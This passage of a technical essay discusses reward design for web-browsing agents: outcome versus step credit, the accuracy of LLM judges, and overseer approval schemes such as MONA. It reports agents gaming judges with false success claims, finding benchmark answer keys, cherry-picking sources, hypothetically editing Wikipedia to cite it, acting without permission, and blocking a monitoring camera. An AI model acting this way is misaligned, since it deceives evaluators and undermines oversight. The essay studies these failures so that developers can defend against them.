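Equal weight per attempt is not always the right choice, and OpenWebRL by design gives longer attempts more weight. The right weighting depends on what the long attempts contain. If most are agents stuck in a loop, they should count for less, but if they are long searches that eventually succeed, reducing their weight could teach the agent to give up early.

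### Do step labels contain more information?

The main theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggests that an outcome score is a better substitute for a score at every step than these remedies imply. When training uses a fixed set of attempts with good coverage, a developer who has only the total reward for each attempt needs more attempts than one who has a reward for every step, but only by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

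The traditional worry is that learning from totals requires data on whole sequences. If the agent that collected the data takes the desired action half the time at each of ten steps, the full sequence appears in only one attempt in 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that it is enough to cover each situation and action separately. Their condition limits

$$C=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_t(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{data}}_t(s,a)},$$

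where $d_t(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ and taking action $a$ there, under the desired policy $\pi$ or in the data.

A final score can be divided among steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. Suppose two queries lead to the same results page, where the agent can open either of two links. The first query scores 0.5 in total with the first link and 0.7 with the second. The second query scores 0.6 with the first link. The second link is evidently worth 0.2 more than the first, so the second query should score 0.8 with the second link, even if no attempt has combined them.

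The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. What happens next must also depend only on that state and action, not on how the agent got there. The data must cover everything the desired policy would do, and the developer's model must be able to represent the true rewards.

Browsing can meet the condition on rewards, since the developer can treat the whole score as a reward for the last step. The condition on states is harder to meet because a browsing agent's state includes what it has read, and two attempts that read different pages never return to exactly the same state. Covering every state and action then means covering every whole sequence, and $C$ is back to 1,024 in the ten-step example. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee becomes weak.

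In some browsing tasks, such as WebShop, the current page and selected options determine most of what can follow, and different routes often lead to the same product. GiGPO's good result on WebShop depends on finding these repeated situations. Notes can also make different routes equivalent. Once an agent has written down that the two newest orders contain no shampoo, it no longer matters which order it opened first. For a research agent that reads hundreds of different pages, exact matches will be rare, so the developer has to rely on the model to identify similar situations.

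Coverage is the other obstacle. If no attempt in the data opens the second page, $C$ is infinite, and labeling each step of those attempts would not help. The theorem also assumes that the data is already collected. Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie later showed that when an agent has to explore for itself, having only a total can make some problems exponentially harder.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithm, not a lack of information in the outcomes. OPRL's result on WebShop fits this view. OPRL scored nine points higher than RLOO with the same kind of success labels and no extra attempts per round, so RLOO must have left some of the labels' information unused. IPR and EEF are weaker evidence because every restart gives them another outcome to learn from.

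## What does a score on the final answer miss?

Dividing a final score more accurately among an agent's steps helps only if the score itself is sound. An agent can score well by guessing, picking sources that would persuade the scorer, copying a leaked answer or doing something harmful along the way. Training then reinforces that behaviour just as it would reinforce a good search.

The simplest thing a score on the final answer misses is a lucky guess. A right-or-wrong check gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to both a wrong answer and an agent that admits it found nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 more on average than admitting failure, unless the developer penalises wrong answers. *ClawTrack* (2026) points out that filters based on outcomes keep lucky successes along with their flawed steps, so an agent that copies its own successes will copy those steps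 too.

### Two warnings from WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues asked people to judge answers by their references because checking a claim against a quoted passage is much easier than researching it. They warned that this encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even if the passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A rater who sees three quotations in favour of a claim can't tell that the agent also read five against it. The researchers saw early signs of this problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected it to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggested debate as one remedy, with models learning to find evidence both for and against a claim.

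Nakano and colleagues also warned that if WebGPT could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia and then cite the edited page. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour once the model stumbled on it, even if no human had demonstrated it. The reward model's input would show only that a reputable site agreed with the answer. They considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low, since it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. They wanted stronger proof of safety before giving more capable models web access, even during training, and proposed tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

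Later agents can do more than follow links. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model as overly agentic at times in coding and computer use, "taking risky actions without first seeking user permission". Such an attempt still passes a check on the final state if the result is right.

### How often do judges accept failures?

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how well automatic scorers agree with experts. Six web-agent researchers labelled 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five benchmarks. For each attempt, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. On a subset that two people labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

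The table shows the benchmarks' own rules and four of the 12 judges. Precision is the share of attempts the scorer accepts that the experts counted as successes. Recall is the share of real successes that the scorer accepts.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, simplified judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simplified judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
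| AER-C, an earlier judge | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. The rules accepted fewer failures but missed almost half of the successes. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it allowed only the name alone.

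These errors can change which agent looks best. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, but both automatic methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. The GPT-4o judge gave Qwen2.5-VL 52.6% and GPT-4o 50.0%, and the rules gave them 29.5% and 25.6%.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successes and 15% of failures. On tasks that the agent solves half the time, 84% of the accepted attempts are real successes. On tasks that it solves 5% of the time, only 22% are. GRPO gives a lone accepted attempt its largest value on these hard tasks, where that attempt is most likely to be a failure that the judge accepted by mistake.

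Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent opened the wrong product but described it as the one in the second row and second column, and the judge accepted the description. A third put a box of cereal in the shopping cart without buying it, and the judge called this a purchase.

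Judges were much worse at spotting side effects. When a GPT-4o mini judge flagged an attempt, the experts agreed about 7% of the time. It also missed 24% to 68% of the real cases, depending on whether it saw screenshots, page text, both or neither. A developer who used those flags as penalties would mostly punish harmless attempts.

Newer judges wrongly accept fewer failed attempts. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three designs with human labels in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They labelled 140 attempts in-house, and outside annotators labelled 106 from Online-Mind2Web.

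| Judge | Failures accepted, in-house set | Failures accepted, Online-Mind2Web | Successes rejected, in-house set | Successes rejected, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

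Putting a stronger model into an old judge reduced false acceptances, but the judge then rejected more real successes. The Universal Verifier, which the team designed, writes a list of criteria from the task alone, finds the most relevant screenshots for each one, and gives the screenshots priority over the agent's claims. The 1% figure makes the verifier look better than it is, because the team refined it on those same 140 attempts. The 8% figure is fairer, although the annotators could see the verifier's criteria as they worked.

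Published success rates may be too high for the same reason. The WebVoyager benchmark's own judge gave GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6% and the smaller agent Fara-7B 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave them 71.0% and 37.9%. OpenWebRL's 74.1% on WebVoyager follows that benchmark's standard procedure, so it may also be too high.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful, and considered eight to be failures under their own guidelines. Their outside annotators also changed 16.6% of their own verdicts after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure.

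A judge can also look for evidence itself. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's closing message as a claim to check. When its verifier has access to the machine, it reads files and databases as well as the screen. In phone, desktop and scientific-software tests, the verifier rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of success and gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of attempts. On recorded WebArena attempts, where it had only the recording, its accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 75.4% to 81.3% for three other judges. Much of the advantage seems to depend on looking for evidence that the agent didn't record.

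### Training against a flawed judge

A judge that makes random mistakes mostly slows training down. It does more harm if the agent can trigger the same mistake repeatedly, as happened in OpenWebRL's run with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge. Yang and colleagues instead trained their own judge, which matched GPT-4.1's verdicts on 89.8% of 500 attempts from different stages of training, so it is a good copy of GPT-4.1, including any mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes consistently.

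Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which mistake a model would exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Some of their judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". A trick can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

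$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in a training round (256), $\hat p$ is how often the model produces the trick before training, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. A trick that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per round.

The model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The first trick to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. It exploited no judge on easy problems, where a trick earns a smaller advantage because other attempts in the group usually succeed without tricks.

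Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model to use the tricks, since the original model almost never used them. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 rounds. The coverage problem therefore applies to bad actions as well as good ones, since an agent that never edits Wikipedia can't learn that doing so raises its score. More exploration during training will lead the agent to discover more good and bad actions.

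The first trick to expect from a browsing agent is probably a false claim of success, which can arise without anyone planting it. If 20% of attempts end in a false claim and the judge accepts a quarter of those, 5% of all attempts receive an undeserved reward. A forgery that always fools the judge but appears only once in 100,000 attempts would be rewarded 5,000 times less often.

Training against a strong judge can still bring real improvement. *CLIFT* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Gemma 4 on simulated business apps. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and separate programs checked real success. Ordinary GRPO on the judge's scores raised success from 61.8% to 64.7%, but also lengthened successful attempts from 15.4 steps to 18.5. With CLIFT, success reached 72.6% and successful attempts took 16.0 steps.

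CLIFT adds yes-or-no questions about the agent's behaviour on each page, answered by a copy of the agent's base model that hasn't had the new training. A question counts only if its answers have reliably agreed with the judge's scores on that kind of page. The rise in independently checked success suggests that the agent did more than learn to exploit the judge, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure exploitation. The design offers little protection against it. Answers that agree with the judge can repeat its mistakes, and the extra score can never be negative, so evidence of failure doesn't reduce the reward for an attempt that the judge wrongly accepted.

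The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes judge robustness under sustained training as an open problem. It covers SmartSnap, a method that trains agents to collect visual evidence of their success so that a small judge can check a few screenshots instead of the full record. Like WebGPT's references, these screenshots make judging easier but also give the agent an incentive to choose flattering evidence.

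### Finding the answer key

An exact answer key avoids the judge's errors, but an agent with web access may find the key. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after an improved detection system flagged answers the model had reached in unintended ways. The system flagged 11 cases in the multi-agent test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes a case in which the model inferred that a question might come from a test, identified the test, and got the answers from public material.

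Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. It could evidently solve most of them without the leaks, but a score on the final answer would have been the same whichever way it got those eight. The correction lowered the overall score only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. These were tests, so the shortcut earned no training reward. In training, it would have earned full reward, and finding an answer key to the whole benchmark would then have raised the agent's reward more than any improvement in how it searches.

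*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case among agents that were being automatically improved at finding defects in code. One agent read the expected answers and referred to them in its written reasoning. The developers caught it because it passed a test case that happened to be impossible to pass without cheating. In another case, a change to an agent's wording raised its score without making it better at identifying defects. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories that the developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on all 54 repositories.

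Even searching can have side effects. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post about Anthropic's tests, notes that some commercial sites automatically turn search queries into lasting public pages. The agents' searches therefore left traces that later agents could come across. WebGPT's developers had relied on queries and links being nearly harmless.

### Should an overseer approve the steps instead?

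Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022) for building AI systems out of reasoning steps that people can understand and evaluate, instead of training them on whatever produces good results. People can then see how the system reached its answer, and the system has less incentive to game a final measure.

Step rewards that help an agent learn faster don't necessarily meet this standard. IPR's step scores, for example, come from final rewards, so if editing Wikipedia makes success more likely, the edit gets a high score.

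In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, an action at step $t$ gets credit for every later reward. In MONA, it gets only its immediate reward $r_t$ and an overseer's approval $g$, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be:

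$$\text{ordinary credit}=\sum_{k=t}^{n}r_k,\qquad \text{MONA credit}=r_t+g(h_t,a_t).$$

An agent might edit a Wikipedia page and later cite it. Under ordinary training, the edit gets credit when the answer scores well. Under MONA, it gets credit only if the overseer approves of the edit, and an overseer has little reason to approve of a question-answering agent changing an encyclopedia. This works even if nobody later notices that the agent had altered the page it cited. But the approval must not depend on how the attempt turns out, or the agent will again have an incentive to make the edit.

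Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in small settings without a browser. In one, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. In another, an agent in a grid world could block the camera that monitored it. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to multi-step exploits, which MONA prevented.

MONA doesn't stop an agent from fooling the overseer within a single step. This matters for browsing because an overseer judges a click partly by the reason the agent gives for it, and AgentRewardBench's judges often accepted false reasons. People also agree less about process than about outcomes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among Rosset and colleagues' annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 on outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 on process.

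Step approval also costs more. Judging every step separately in OpenWebRL, at 9 to 14 steps per attempt, would raise the cost of judging from about $545 to between $4,900 and $7,600. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) that outcome labels alone produced about as many correct answers with less labelling, but that getting the reasoning right as well required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the developer cares about how the model reaches its answer.

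### Searches that look pointless

The strongest objection for a browsing agent is that a useful search may look pointless until it succeeds. In the earlier two-page example, reading on raises the success rate from 60% to 90%. Suppose the overseer thinks reading on usually wastes time and puts its chance of success at 55%. An agent trained on that opinion will stop at the first page and lose 30 percentage points. If it is trained on the final score instead, it can learn to read on, provided it tries doing so often enough during training.

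Approval works better when a sensible search finds nothing. Opening the newest order to look for shampoo is a reasonable step even if the order contains none, and an overseer can credit it however the attempt ends, which an outcome-only reward can't do. The overseer only needs to know that looking is worthwhile in that situation, not what the page contains. So approval can teach exploration within a task if the overseer values it, though it is poorly suited to teaching strategies that nobody has thought of.

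Overseers can also learn from outcomes. A developer could collect varied attempts, notice that the second page often has the answer, and start approving the click that opens it. If the same review showed that citing an edited Wikipedia page scores well, the developer could refuse to approve that. Progress would be slower because someone has to understand each new strategy before the agent can learn it.

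A developer can also collect both kinds of score without adding them together. The Universal Verifier gives full process credit to an agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login page, while still recording that the user didn't get the item. ClawTrack keeps an attempt for training only if the answer is correct and the process scores at least 0.65. This removes some lucky guesses, but it will also remove successful searches that the grader scores too low.

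During exploration, it may make more sense to set different rules for different actions. Opening another page of results takes little time and is usually easy to undo, so a developer can use the final score to judge whether it was worthwhile. A payment or a public edit may be impossible to undo, so the developer has good reason to require approval first, even if this rules out some routes that would have succeeded.
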